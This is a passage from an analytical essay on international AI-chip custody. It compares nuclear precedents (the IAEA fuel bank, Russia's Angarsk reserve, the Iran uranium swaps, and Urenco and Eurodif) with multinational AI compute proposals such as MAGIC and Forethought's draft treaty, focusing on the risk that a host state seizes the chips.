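Unlike uranium, chips would not need to be moved by rail to be useful, because their owners could use them over data cables. But if a site's cables and electricity all crossed one neighbour's territory, that neighbour could shut the site down by cutting them. This might be reassuring if each rival had the same ability, but the site would not really be neutral if only one did.

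### A reserve that stays at home, and a power the IAEA hardly uses

Russia set up its own reserve much faster. It made the offer in June 2007 and had filled a store at Angarsk in Siberia by November 2010, before the IAEA's board had approved the bank. Yudin reports that preparing the store cost only about $1 million. Russia already had the site and the uranium, which was worth about $300 million in early 2011, and it paid the costs itself.

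| | IAEA bank in Kazakhstan | Russian reserve at Angarsk |
|---|---|---|
| Stock | 90 tonnes of LEU | 120 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride, containing about 80 tonnes of uranium |
| Owner | The IAEA | Russia, until it hands the uranium over in St Petersburg |
| Who orders a release | The Director General | The Director General, but Russia has to license and deliver the shipment |
| Disputes | Three arbitrators | Consultations between Russia and the IAEA |
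| How it ends | At the end of a ten-year term, by agreement, or after a serious breach | One year after either side gives notice, at any time |

The Director General can draw on the Angarsk reserve without the approval of the board, which might include the governments that had cut off a country's fuel. But the country would still depend on Russia to deliver the fuel, even if the two had fallen out. The nearest equivalent for chips would be a data centre in the United States, with the US government promising other countries a share of the computing. This would be cheap and quick to arrange, but the United States could seize the chips as easily as before.

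The IAEA also has an older power that comes closer to holding chips on their owners' behalf. Under Article XII.A.5 of its Statute, it can require a country to deposit with it any plutonium and similar material beyond what the country's research and reactors need, to prevent stockpiling. The country can ask for the material back for those uses, and the agency must return it promptly. The article applies only to the agency's own projects and to arrangements in which governments have asked the agency to carry out inspections.

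The agency has hardly used this power. Between 1978 and 1982, experts from its member states tried to design an international plutonium store around it, but they could not agree on what counted as surplus or on what terms a country could get its plutonium back. A chip agreement could similarly let each country keep the chips it needs for approved work and deposit the rest. But countries would find it even harder to agree on what counts as surplus, because they could use almost any number of chips to run AI models that answer questions and write programs.

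### Iran's uranium, from 2009 to 2015

The attempts to move Iran's uranium are closer to what a chip agreement would involve than the uranium bank in Kazakhstan is, because they concerned a valuable stock belonging to a state whose intentions others feared. Other states didn't distrust Kazakhstan much, and the bank's uranium had never belonged to a rival.

In 2009 Iran needed fuel for a small research reactor in Tehran that produces medical isotopes and uses uranium enriched to nearly 20%. That October the United States, Russia and France, working with the IAEA, offered a swap. Iran would send about 1,200 kg of LEU, most of its stock, to Russia for further enrichment, and France would then make it into fuel. The swap would leave Iran with too little LEU for a bomb until it produced more, giving diplomats perhaps a year to negotiate.

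Iran's negotiators accepted the idea in principle, but the government backed away after politicians from several factions attacked it. Iran would have had to give up its uranium first and then wait about a year for the fuel. It already had a grievance against France, because it had invested in the French-based enrichment company Eurodif and never received any enriched uranium. Iran asked instead to hand over the uranium on its own soil when the fuel arrived. The other governments refused because they had made the offer mainly to get the uranium out of Iran quickly, and it would have stayed there until then.

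Brazil and Turkey tried to solve this problem with the Tehran Declaration, which they signed with Iran in May 2010. Iran would deposit 1,200 kg of LEU in Turkey. The uranium would remain Iranian property, and both Iran and the IAEA could post observers there. If the fuel did not arrive within a year, Turkey would return the uranium at Iran's request. The plan was an almost pure example of custody in a neutral state, and it addressed Iran's fear of handing over its uranium and getting nothing back.

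It failed because circumstances changed during the negotiations. Iran had kept enriching uranium, and by May it had about twice the 1,200 kg, so it could have made the deposit and still had enough LEU at home for a bomb. It had also begun enriching to nearly 20% itself and intended to continue. Meanwhile, the United States had won Russian and Chinese support for new sanctions, which the UN Security Council adopted in June, with Brazil and Turkey voting against. A fixed deposit of chips would have the same weakness if factories kept making more, which is another reason to deposit a share of each year's new chips instead.

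Iran shipped low-enriched uranium to Russia in December 2015, under the nuclear deal it had reached with six major powers that July. It sent about 11 tonnes and received natural uranium in exchange, according to Antena 3's *Kazahstanul se oferă să depoziteze uraniul îmbogățit al Iranului*. Both Iran and the United States were willing to let Russia take the uranium, and Iran stood to gain relief from sanctions a few weeks later. Iran also kept some of its enrichment plants, so it could eventually replace the stock.

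Iran no longer owned the uranium it had shipped out, so nobody had to promise to return it. That made the exchange simple, but it also left Iran with no deposit to lose if it later broke the limits. After President Trump took the United States out of the deal in 2018, Iran started building up its stock again. The IAEA estimated that by June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, according to RFE/RL's *Iran's Uranium Stockpile May Put Kazakhstan At The Center Of A Nuclear Deal*. That would be enough for about ten bombs if enriched further.

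### No host that both sides would accept

In June 2025 Russia offered to take this highly enriched uranium too. That month Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants, and much of the uranium is thought to lie under the rubble. A second war began on 28 February 2026. In May, as the two sides discussed a truce, Grossi told the *Financial Times* that Kazakhstan had said it was willing to take the stock if Iran and the United States reached a deal (summarised in Dawn's *Kazakhstan open to taking Iran's uranium stockpile, IAEA chief tells FT*, 2026). According to Antena 3, Grossi pointed to the LEU bank as proof that there was a safe place for it.

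The bank could not take Iran's uranium under its host-state agreement, which allows the storehouse to hold only uranium that the IAEA owns, enriched to no more than 4.95%, in at most 60 cylinders. It already holds 60. Iran's uranium would have to be dug out, and it would need a separate store, a new treaty and a decision on who owned it.

The choice of host was a bigger obstacle. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a research organisation that studies conflicts, told RFE/RL that Iran would want a host it could trust to return the uranium if the United States broke its promises, and that only Russia and China qualified. Trump said he would not be "comfortable" with either. He had earlier wanted to bring the uranium to the United States, which Iran rejected outright. Kazakhstan is on good terms with all sides, but Iran had little reason to believe it would defy Washington by returning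 the uranium.

The interim accord that the United States and Iran announced in June did not require Iran to send its uranium to another country. Its minimum requirement was that Iran dilute the uranium on site under IAEA supervision, according to Today.Az's *US-Iran interim accord links nuclear curbs to economic revival* (2026), and the two sides gave themselves 60 days to negotiate the rest. Vaez had expected Iran to prefer diluting some of the uranium at home, because it could do so gradually while checking whether the United States was keeping its commitments.

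The two countries still had no final agreement in November. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said in an interview that the stock would not leave the country (JNS, *Iran's top diplomat sets 'red lines' on uranium stockpile*). Later that month another Iranian diplomat repeated that it would stay under Iranian sovereignty and IAEA supervision (1news.az, *Iran will keep enriched uranium on its territory*). In practice there is little supervision. Iran has not let inspectors return to any of the sites bombed in June 2025 (Al-Monitor, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026).

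Iran wanted a host that would give the uranium back, but the United States did not. The owner of deposited chips and its rivals would probably disagree in the same way. They would have one advantage that Iran lacked, because both powers would deposit chips and each would risk losing its own if it cheated.

### How chips differ from uranium

The bank in Kazakhstan works partly because nobody needs to touch the uranium. An IAEA official assured Kazakh journalists that it can be "very safely stored, handled and managed for a long period", according to The Astana Times' *IAEA Assures Kazakh Public Uranium Bank Will Be Safe, Secure Facility*. The agency can seal the cylinders and check the seals from time to time. Chips in use need technicians in the building every day, and their owners constantly send them work. An outside body could use locks and seals to keep people out of such a site, but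 it couldn't control what the chips did unless it also ran the site or watched the operator closely. If a local operator like the Ulba plant ran the site, the host country could take that control.

Leaving the chips idle instead would be expensive. The 400,000 chips in the earlier example would cost more than 80 times the fuel bank's entire budget, and they would lose most of their value well before a ten-year agreement expired. The fuel bank received its first cylinder almost nine years after the board's decision, and chips bought at the start of such a process would be obsolete by the end.

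The bank is also too small for anyone to depend on. It holds enough uranium to fill one large reactor once, and the world has around 440 reactors in operation. If Kazakhstan seized it, no country would lose power, and the IAEA could buy more uranium on the market. If a host country seized a large chip site, the owners would immediately lose computing capacity they rely on.

If all 90 tonnes of uranium in Kazakhstan were at the maximum permitted enrichment of 4.95%, an enrichment plant could turn them into roughly four tonnes of bomb-grade uranium, enough for about 150 bombs by the IAEA's usual measure of 25 kg of U-235 each. But Kazakhstan has no enrichment plant, and its neighbours Russia and China, which do, already have all the bomb material they want. Other countries that might want the stock would have trouble using it. By contrast, the United States and China are the countries best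 able to use seized AI chips, and they may also want them most. A host country without an AI industry would, like Kazakhstan, have trouble using what it seized, but finding foreign engineers is much easier than building an enrichment plant.

Iran could not have used its uranium while it was in Turkey, but a country could keep using its chips remotely while a neutral state held them. The owner would therefore give up much less by depositing chips, as long as the host kept the connection open.

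Returning the chips is also less of a danger because the data centre would stay behind. A country that withdrew from a chip agreement and demanded its chips back would have to ship hundreds of thousands of processors home and install them in a building with enough power, cooling and cabling. That could take months even if the country had prepared. If it took six months, a large training run on 200,000 chips would finish about seven months after the demand. An agreement could therefore give the owner the right of return that Iran insisted on and still give its rivals about half a year to respond, as long as the owner did not have many other chips at home.

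## Urenco and Eurodif: enrichment plants with several owner states

Two European companies from the 1970s are the main precedents for a chip site that several states own. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands founded Urenco, which enriches uranium in all three countries. France and its partners founded Eurodif, which had a single plant in France and gave each partner a share of the output. Both enriched uranium on a large scale for decades. But no host government ever tried to seize a plant from its partners, so neither company's history proves that joint ownership prevents seizure.

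### Why countries share an enrichment plant

Enrichment separates uranium-235 (U-235) from slightly heavier uranium atoms. Plants use a gas, uranium hexafluoride. The older method, gaseous diffusion, pumps the gas through porous membranes, which molecules containing U-235 pass through slightly faster. Each pass changes the mixture so little that making reactor fuel takes more than a thousand passes and a huge amount of electricity. The newer method uses centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders in which the heavier molecules drift towards the wall. Operators feed the gas from near the centre into the next cylinder, and repeat this until it contains enough U-235. Centrifuges need far less electricity, so most newer plants use them.

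Enriching uranium for reactor fuel takes much of the work needed to enrich it for a bomb. The IAEA's *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005), written by an expert group from 26 countries, puts the share at six tenths for uranium enriched to 3.5% and nine tenths for 20%. The group estimated that a country with an enrichment plant could make enough material for one bomb in as little as a few months.

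A large commercial plant would be much faster. Enriching natural uranium into enough material for one bomb takes roughly 5,000 separative work units (SWU), the standard measure of enrichment work. In 2005 Urenco's three plants had a combined capacity of about 6 million SWU a year. A host that seized a plant of average capacity could in theory make enough material for more than one bomb a day, once its engineers had rearranged the piping.

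Countries share enrichment plants mainly because of the cost of building them. A plant makes commercial sense only for a country with many reactors or a company that sells abroad. Each of Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands was developing centrifuges and could have supplied its own power stations, but not at a competitive price.

The partners also had a political reason for sharing plants. Around 1970, the prospect of an enrichment plant in West Germany made many people nervous, so the first German-owned capacity went into a joint plant in the Netherlands with an international staff. This kept a sensitive plant out of West Germany for a while, but the country remained free to build one, and Urenco later opened a plant at Gronau, near the Dutch border. Urenco also had a rule for rotating enrichment contracts among the partners. In *The Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, Scheinman (2004) thinks this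 rule could be seen as an attempt to delay the German plant. Lawrence Scheinman first published the study in 1981, after working on nuclear policy in the Carter administration.

### Urenco: a veto for each government

The three governments signed the Treaty of Almelo on 4 March 1970, and it took effect on 19 July 1971, according to the UK government's *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971). Britain had explained the plan to its parliament a few months before the signing (Hansard, 1969). One joint company, headquartered in Britain, would own and run the plants, and another, headquartered in Germany, would design and build them. The first plants would be at Capenhurst in England and Almelo in the Netherlands.

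The treaty leaves business decisions to managers, who run the plants and find customers, and political decisions to a Joint Committee of the three governments. The committee deals with inspections, secrecy, the suitability of customers, technology transfers and the location of major plants. Each government has one vote, and all decisions must be unanimous.

The Dutch government used this veto in the 1970s. In 1975 West Germany agreed to supply Brazil with uranium that Urenco would enrich. International inspectors would monitor the uranium, but Brazil could extract plutonium from the used fuel and store it as it liked. The Dutch thought these terms were too lax. West Germany had to renegotiate, and Brazil agreed to put any such plutonium in an acceptable international store. Scheinman points out that the dispute did not disrupt the plants.

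The veto worked because the sale needed Urenco's cooperation, but a government can send troops into a plant on its own territory without the committee's approval.

Joint ownership proved less durable than the veto. The partners had planned to invest equally in every plant. By the mid-1970s they disagreed about when to build new plants and how to sell the output, so the host took two thirds of each new investment and the other two partners shared the rest. The host's share later rose to 90%, and the management of each plant became more national. The partners also gave up on developing a single centrifuge, because each had spent heavily on its own design. Through the late 1970s and the 1980s, Urenco was in effect three national companies working together under a common treaty.

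In 1993 the partners merged the business again and divided the work, with plant design going to Britain, centrifuge manufacturing to the Netherlands, and research to Germany. This matters for a seizure because no partner can now do all of this work alone.

The division of labour limits what a departing country could build later, but does little to stop it from using what it already has. Any partner may leave the treaty with a year's notice, and the IAEA experts considered what would happen next. The departing country could set up a national company to take over the plant on its territory, and the plant would keep running. But the country would have trouble making centrifuges for new plants and rebuilding its research, because its former partners would have the factories and the specialists.

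Urenco went further in the United States, where it opened a plant in New Mexico in 2010. The three governments first signed an agreement with Washington on how classified information could enter the country and how information from the plant could be sent back. In The Washington Institute's *An “Enrichment Consortium” Is No Panacea for the Iran Nuclear Dilemma*, Richard Nephew, a former US deputy envoy for Iran, and Patrick Clawson call this a "black-box" plant. The host has no access to the technology, which keeps it from copying the centrifuges in peacetime. But if it seized the building, its engineers could keep the centrifuges running until they failed, and could also take one apart.

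### What A. Q. Khan took from the Netherlands

Urenco's worst failure was the theft of centrifuge designs by Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist. In the early 1970s, Khan worked for an Amsterdam company that did research for Urenco's Dutch partner, and his tasks included translating German centrifuge documents. He took the designs home to Pakistan at the end of 1975 and led the enrichment programme that produced material for Pakistan's bombs. He later passed the designs to Iran and Libya.

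Frank von Hippel, a physicist at Princeton University, argued in 2011 that every enrichment plant in the world should come under multinational control, with Urenco as the model. Joshua Pollack, an arms control analyst, replied in *Rethinking Multinational Consortia* (2011), "Really, has there been a bigger disaster for nonproliferation?" He lists Brazil, Iraq, Pakistan, Iran, Libya and North Korea as countries that benefited from Urenco's technology without its consent. He also cites Eurochemic, a company that 13 European countries set up in Belgium to extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. Eurochemic published its plant's plans, and North Korea used them.

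It isn't obvious that joint ownership caused all this, because national programmes lose secrets too. The Soviet Union got much of its first bomb design from spies in the American programme. But a joint venture gives more people from more countries a legitimate reason to see sensitive documents. Khan could read German designs in the Netherlands because the partners pooled their work. Eurochemic was partly a training centre, so spreading knowledge was one of its purposes.

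### Eurodif: a share of the output, and nothing else

Eurodif had one plant, at Tricastin in the south of France, which used gaseous diffusion. Each partner invested in proportion to the share of output it would receive. France ran the plant under French law alone. It kept the design of the porous membranes secret from its partners, but shared less sensitive technology and gave their companies some of the equipment contracts.

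The partners could vote on large decisions, but it is less clear how much information they had about them. In 1981 Scheinman thought they received enough data to make informed judgements. The IAEA experts were more doubtful in 2005, when France was about to replace the old plant with centrifuges. The partners could take part in the decision to switch, but had no way to check the technical risks and had to trust the host's confidential assessment. France got the new centrifuges from Urenco through a joint venture, under another treaty with the three Urenco governments. The text published by the UK government records that the French company Areva intended to use them for purposes other than making weapons-grade uranium.

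Falling demand strained Eurodif more than disputes about technology did. Italy had committed to buy 23% of the output, but it built fewer reactors than planned and still had to take and pay for its share. In 1980 the French partner, Cogema, agreed to buy part of Italy's stake, which gave France a majority. A partner that no longer needs its share is likely to sell it to the host, which has the most use for it, so a joint venture can become a national plant over time without anybody seizing it.

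Iran joined Eurodif in the mid-1970s by taking over a 10% stake from Sweden, which it held through Sofidif, a French-Iranian company that owned a quarter of Eurodif. According to Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment*, the Shah lent the French Atomic Energy Commission $1 billion in 1974 to build the plant, and the loan would have entitled Iran to buy a tenth of the enriched uranium. In 1977 Iran paid another $180 million in advance for enrichment. At full production Eurodif supplied almost 100 reactors, so Iran's tenth would have been enough for about ten.

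The 1979 revolution ended the arrangement the same year the plant began operating. Ayatollah Khomeini had no interest in nuclear power at first, so the new government cancelled the contract and stopped paying. Iran then asked for its loan back with interest, while France claimed compensation for the cancelled orders. The dispute lasted until the end of 1991, when France agreed to repay Iran a total of $1.6 billion. American consumer prices had nearly tripled since 1974, so Iran got back less purchasing power than it had lent.

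By then Iran wanted the uranium after all. France replied that the contract had expired in 1990 and refused to deliver it, even though Iran was still an indirect shareholder. Eurodif never supplied Iran with fuel.

Nephew and Clawson report that Iranian officials still blame American pressure on France and cite the episode as proof that Iran needs its own enrichment plants. The officials leave out that Iran cancelled first. But the later refusal to deliver is harder to defend, and it is the part that matters for any future partner. Iran's stake gave it no way to make the operator deliver, and the uranium was in France. The practical damage was small because Iran had no working power reactor until 2011, but a country that depended on the fuel would have been in serious trouble.

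The same arrangement protected France's technology. Iran was a partner in Eurodif for years but learned nothing useful about enrichment from it. The centrifuge designs it eventually used came from Urenco through Khan, though Iran had never been a partner in Urenco.

### A later version in Siberia

In 2007 Russia and Kazakhstan founded the International Uranium Enrichment Centre at Angarsk, the Siberian city where Russia also keeps the fuel reserve described earlier. Armenia and Ukraine joined later. All three partners took small shares, and Russia kept a large majority. The design closely follows Eurodif's. Partners invest and receive enrichment services, while Russia runs the plant and keeps the centrifuge technology to itself.

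| | Urenco | Eurodif | Angarsk centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | British, Dutch and German shareholders | France, Belgium, Italy and Spain, and Iran indirectly | Russia, with small shares for Kazakhstan, Armenia and Ukraine |
| Plants | One in each founding state, and one in the United States | One, in France | One, in Russia |
| Political control | Three governments, which must agree unanimously | Partners join in large decisions; France runs the plant under French law | Russia, as host and majority owner |
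| Access to technology | The three founding states | France | Russia |

Around the time it was planning the centre, Russia offered Iran a similar arrangement, in which Iran would give up enrichment at home and join a company that enriched uranium in Russia. Iran gave mixed signals, and Arms Control Today suggests that its experience with Eurodif may explain its reluctance.

A minority partner in another country's plant has very little bargaining power. For example, Ukraine's share in the Angarsk centre did not stop Russia from seizing Crimea in 2014. Ukraine did not buy the share for that purpose, and it was far too small to influence such a decision.

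### What the studies say about a takeover by the host

Scheinman thought joint ownership would restrain a host because a government would have to cross "a much higher political threshold" to break its commitments at a shared plant than at one it controlled alone. The argument is plausible, but he had no case to test it on. He also wrote that an institution can reinforce an agreement among states but cannot replace one that does not exist. The ventures he studied mostly involved technically advanced Western European countries with common interests, and even they found it hard to run a plant together.

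He took two further objections seriously. Engineers could learn skills at a joint plant and use them in a secret national one. A joint plant might also make a dangerous activity look respectable, so that countries would start it sooner. He answered that joint plants should be one part of a wider set of rules, which would also cover who may use the product and for what.

The IAEA experts of 2005 addressed takeover more directly, describing a host that creates a political emergency, expels the foreign staff, leaves the Non-Proliferation Treaty and runs the plant without international control. They wrote that a joint plant shares this weakness with a national one, but they still preferred the joint plant, provided it had a multinational staff and the partners' activities depended on each other. A takeover would at least alienate the partners and warn everyone else, and it might bring retaliation.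 They hoped the warning would come in time for others to act within three months, which is also the notice a country must give before leaving the treaty.

As extra precautions, they suggested that a host could give up its right to leave the treaty, accept that inspections would continue if it left anyway, or promise to return the equipment it had received through the partnership. These precautions all depend on the host keeping its promises, and a host that had just expelled its partners' engineers would already have broken several.

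The summary of their study is more optimistic than the analysis. It suggests that an arrangement like Urenco's can make a breakout by one partner "extremely difficult", but the experts found that a partner leaving Urenco could keep its plant running, which is all a quick breakout needs. The praise for Eurodif is also weakly supported, because France already had nuclear weapons and the means to make more, so it had no reason to seize its own plant for bombs. The same was true of Britain and its Urenco plant. Germany and the Netherlands did forgo nuclear weapons, but both were under American protection through NATO, so it is hard to tell how much the Treaty of Almelo contributed.

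### The attempts to make Iran's enrichment multinational

Iran would have been a much harder test of shared ownership. In June 2015, shortly before the nuclear deal, Alexander Glaser, Zia Mian and Frank von Hippel of Princeton proposed in the journal *Science* that Iran's neighbours, and one or more of the six powers negotiating with it, buy a share of Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant. They were planning for when the deal's limits would begin to expire, about ten years later. According to Princeton's summary, *After the deal* (2015), foreign partners would have continuing access to the plant and could see that it served only peaceful purposes.

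The proposal addressed the Khan problem by relying on the fact that all six powers already knew how to enrich uranium. Their engineers could go anywhere in the plant without learning anything dangerous, and the powers would not have to share their own technology with Iran. The Middle Eastern countries could add a regional inspectorate later, as Argentina and Brazil did after giving up their weapons programmes.

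Nobody acted on the idea at the time, but it returned in 2025. On 11 May Iran proposed a joint enrichment venture with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and possibly the United States, according to RFE/RL's *Iran Pitches Enrichment Consortium To Save Nuclear Program*. On 31 May the United States sent Iran an offer that included a similar venture, which Oman had suggested. The IAEA and the United States would supervise the plants, and Washington wanted them outside Iran, according to Axios' *U.S. gives Iran updated nuclear deal offer* (2025). The United States would also help Iran get power reactors. In return, Iran would have to stop all enrichment on its soil once it began to receive any of the benefits, according to The Boston Globe's *US proposes interim step in Iran nuclear talks allowing some enrichment*.

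Both governments could therefore say they supported a joint venture, but they disagreed about who would host it. A senior Iranian official said a venture inside Iran might be worth considering, but one outside was "certainly doomed to fail" (Axios, *Iran could accept nuclear consortium on its soil, Iranian official says*, 2025). On 4 June the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, said abandoning enrichment was completely against Iran's interests (Dawn, *Iran’s Khamenei dismisses US nuclear proposal, vows to keep enriching uranium*, 2025). Israel attacked Iran nine days later, before the next round of talks.

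Nephew and Clawson published their objections just before the attack. They thought the danger came from having centrifuges in Iran at all, whoever operated them. Iran could seize the plant later, and foreign staff would not prevent it. Even American inspectors might become hostages, used as human shields during a breakout. They also saw no shortage of reactor fuel in the region that a new plant would relieve. They did not rule out a joint venture as a face-saving part of a deal, but they wanted negotiators to assume that Iran would one day take all the centrifuges when deciding how many to allow, and to keep inspections as strict as at a national plant.

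This seems right about what a host can physically do, but it is less convincing as a full assessment of the Princeton plan because it gives almost no weight to what foreign engineers might notice before a seizure. Engineers who work in a plant every day know when somebody is changing the pipes, which visiting inspectors might miss.

The idea came up again in February 2026, when Iran was preparing an offer to suspend most nuclear activity for three to five years and then join a regional venture, according to a New York Times report summarised in i24NEWS's *Iran to propose to US a temporary halt to uranium enrichment*. The United States was demanding that Iran permanently dismantle its three main nuclear sites, including Natanz. War broke out within days. The talks were still stuck on Iran's existing stock in November, as webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute,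 mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026) reported, so a joint plant was a distant prospect.

### What would carry over to chips

Urenco's separation of political decisions from business ones would suit a joint chip site well. Managers could handle ordinary work, such as running approved models for customers, while a committee of governments decided on large training runs, new sites and new customers. Unanimity, a weakness in MIRI's draft treaty, would be an advantage here because any partner could block a training run, and a deadlock would prevent training, which is the purpose of a cap.

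As at Urenco, the veto would bind the operator only while the host left the operator in charge.

Eurodif shows the risk of holding a minority share of a site in another country. A partner's share in a chip facility would entitle it to computing time, which the operator could cut off in seconds. This would do more harm than losing a delivery of uranium, because a country can store enough reactor fuel for several years but can't store computing time. Compensation would also come too late. Iran waited 12 years for its final settlement, and a partner's chips would be worthless for most of a wait that long. A minority partner would therefore want other chips that the host could not reach, at home or in another joint site. Urenco's founders each host a plant, so each has something the others need. Iran hosted no plant and had no way to retaliate against Eurodif itself.

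A host that seized a joint chip site would be in much the same position as a country leaving Urenco. It would have working machines and would face difficulty only when it needed new ones. Chip production already depends on companies in several countries, so this difficulty exists even without a joint venture. It would affect a state that wanted to keep expanding for years but would hardly affect a training run of a few weeks.

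Dividing the daily work could slow the host more, but only if the host's own engineers are left out. The neutral host in the earlier example would need about 195 days to finish a large forbidden run, mostly because it had no team. If the site had employed and trained the host's engineers for years, they might start within a month, and the host would finish in about 45 days. Joint staffing could remove the main advantage of choosing a host without an AI industry.

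For such a host, Urenco's American plant is a better model than Eurodif. In New Mexico the host provides the site and foreigners keep the technology, whereas Eurodif's host had expertise that its partners lacked. A chip site could work like the New Mexico plant, with the host supplying land, power and guards while the owners' engineers ran the machines. The host would probably want jobs and training in return for the land and electricity. This arrangement would not help if the host were the United States or China, which could send in their own engineers.

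Secrecy also conflicts with the main purpose of a mixed staff, which is to let each side see what the other is doing. An engineer who may not look at the code can't tell whether a training run is legal. The Princeton group avoided this problem at Natanz by choosing partners that already had the technology, and an American-Chinese staff would nearly meet that condition. Both sides know how to build frontier models, so each has less to learn from the other than Khan had from Urenco. They would still want to hide their best methods, and they would have to guard against copying more carefully than Urenco did. Khan needed years and a whole industry to turn drawings into centrifuges, but a thief with a copy of a model's weights and enough chips could run the model at once.

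The conflict over secrecy would begin before anyone signed an agreement. In 1971 the United States offered to share its diffusion technology with a group of countries if they formed a joint company, but it would not show them the classified details until they committed to building a plant. According to Scheinman, they refused because they suspected a trick to keep them dependent on American supply. China might react the same way if Washington asked it to invest in a site housing American chips that Chinese engineers could not examine.

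Multinational staff would be most useful before a seizure. A host that wants to start training quickly after seizing the chips has to prepare, and foreigners who work in the building might notice new network equipment or unfamiliar engineers weeks ahead. Once the host has expelled the inspectors, the seizure is obvious even without foreign staff.

Without that early warning, the three months the IAEA experts hoped for would be too long, because a host with 400,000 chips would finish the large run in half that time with a 30-day delay.

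The foreign staff would also help deter the host from seizing the facility, because a seizure would antagonize every country whose citizens worked there. The strength of this deterrent depends on which countries those are. France faced few consequences for refusing Iran its uranium, since Iran was already under sanctions. A host would be more reluctant to offend its main trading partners, and probably most reluctant to offend both the United States and China. If it had a secret understanding with one of them, however, only the other would be left to punish it.

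Once the seizure had begun, the same people could become a liability, because both governments would hesitate to bomb the building if the host kept American and Chinese engineers inside. The partners could tell their staff to leave at the first sign of trouble, which would keep them safe but leave the host alone with the chips.

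## Proposals for AI facilities owned or run by several states

Since 2023, researchers have published several designs for AI projects that a group of governments would run together. Most propose building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do nearly all the intellectual work people do, in one shared project while everyone else stops trying to build it. The researchers worried mainly about a race between companies or countries, and most gave less thought to a host government seizing the machines.

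A shared project of this kind would keep training new models, so a government that seized its data centre would also gain a fast network, recent training code and perhaps the best model in the world. This would remove much of the delay that protects chips in a country without an AI industry. But most of these designs leave many chips outside the project, so rivals could still use their own to respond.

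States that share an AI facility must decide who owns the chips, where to keep them, who votes, who can enter the building, and what happens to the chips if a member leaves or the host turns hostile. Existing designs are fairly specific about location but much vaguer about ownership and what happens when a member leaves.

### One site, one country or several

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the most concentrated design, a single secure facility with the world's only permission to train advanced models. It suggests a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, the same ceiling MIRI later chose for its draft treaty. Member governments would ban larger runs everywhere else and make cloud companies enforce the ban, since those companies already track the size of the jobs they sell. The facility would need a neutral location. The paper gives Singapore as an example,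 citing its technical expertise, stable government and good relations with both the United States and China.

MAGIC would police training runs without collecting all the chips. Data centres in America and China could keep running ordinary AI systems, so both countries would still have plenty of hardware if Singapore seized the facility. But Singapore would have the consortium's models and research, which might matter more than the chips.

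In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge University, proposes a partnership between the US government, its allies and companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and OpenAI. The largest clusters would be in the United States. He considers China's participation neither feasible nor desirable because of the risk of espionage. He also considers spreading the data centres over several member countries, but expects this to cost more, weaken security and make it harder to prove that nobody is training a secret model. In one experiment he cites, a small model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train when the work was divided between separate sites.

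Anyone who seized a cluster as large as Belfield's would need to hold it only briefly to complete a training run. He estimates that a run of 10²⁹ FLOP, which he thought possible by 2030, would need tens of millions of H100-equivalents. At the speed assumed earlier, ten million of them would finish a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about 14 hours. The United States would already host, guard and control the cluster, so its allies would mostly be investors in an American project.

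The research organisation Forethought has a design that falls between these two. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, recommended copying the ownership structure of Intelsat, an international satellite company. A newer version, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), turns the idea into a proposal with a short draft treaty. Forethought presents it as work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong.

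The project would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Half of its computing capacity would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. China could join later as an ordinary member. The draft does not include Taiwan among the founders, partly to make it easier for China to join.

If this project had 400,000 H100-equivalents, as in the earlier examples, the United States would host 200,000, enough to finish the large run in 29 days. If the other eight founders shared the rest equally, each would host 25,000 and need nearly eight months. The division would therefore restrain every founder except the United States, which has the most engineers. Its allies could still pool their 200,000 chips to respond, so this design comes closest of all to the "strategic balance" of 1946.

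The draft treaty's threshold is much higher than MIRI's. Members would need the project's approval only for runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, so a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would be legal in any member country without approval. The threshold could change, but at 10²⁷ FLOP the treaty would do little to make a seized site more valuable than an ordinary one.

A 2026 plan for an International Organization Controlling Compute Resources (IOCCR) would gather far more of the chips, concentrating most of the world's frontier computing, for both training and running models, in a few monitored sites. The organisation would start with existing large data centres and might merge them over time. Once the situation was stable, countries would get back a growing share of the capacity for approved uses, with quotas that took account of population and need. Because so few chips would remain elsewhere, anyone who seized these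 sites would come closer to a monopoly on frontier computing than under the other proposals.

| | MAGIC | US-allied project | Intelsat for AGI | IOCCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the chips | Not stated | The partnership, which later sells them | Not stated; members own shares in the project | The organisation controls them; title is unclear |
| Where they stand | One neutral site, perhaps Singapore | The United States | Half in the United States, half in other founding states | A few monitored sites |
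| Who votes | Not stated | Nobody; Washington consults its allies and decides | Members, by investment; the United States has 52% | An executive runs it; members vote on sanctions and pauses |
| Who has physical access | Vetted scientists in separate groups | Staff cleared by US security agencies | Not stated | The organisation, under national oversight |
| If a member leaves or the host turns hostile | Not stated | Allies may withdraw; nothing on their share of the chips | Kill switches and divided model weights; no exit clause | Off switches, then military strikes |

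### Owning the chips and voting on their use

Belfield gives the clearest account of ownership. The partnership would promise in advance to buy the next generation of chips, train a model on them, and later sell or transfer the chips to licensed companies and public bodies in the member countries. This would protect allies slightly against a seizure, because they would gradually build up chips at home, though those chips would always be a generation behind the ones in America.

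Under Forethought's draft, the project would own the models, but the draft does not specify who would own the chips. The project would hire one or more companies to develop AGI, and the obvious candidates are American. If an American contractor owned the chips, the US government could requisition them under domestic law. It would have to break a treaty to seize them if they belonged to an international body with immunity like the IAEA's in Kazakhstan.

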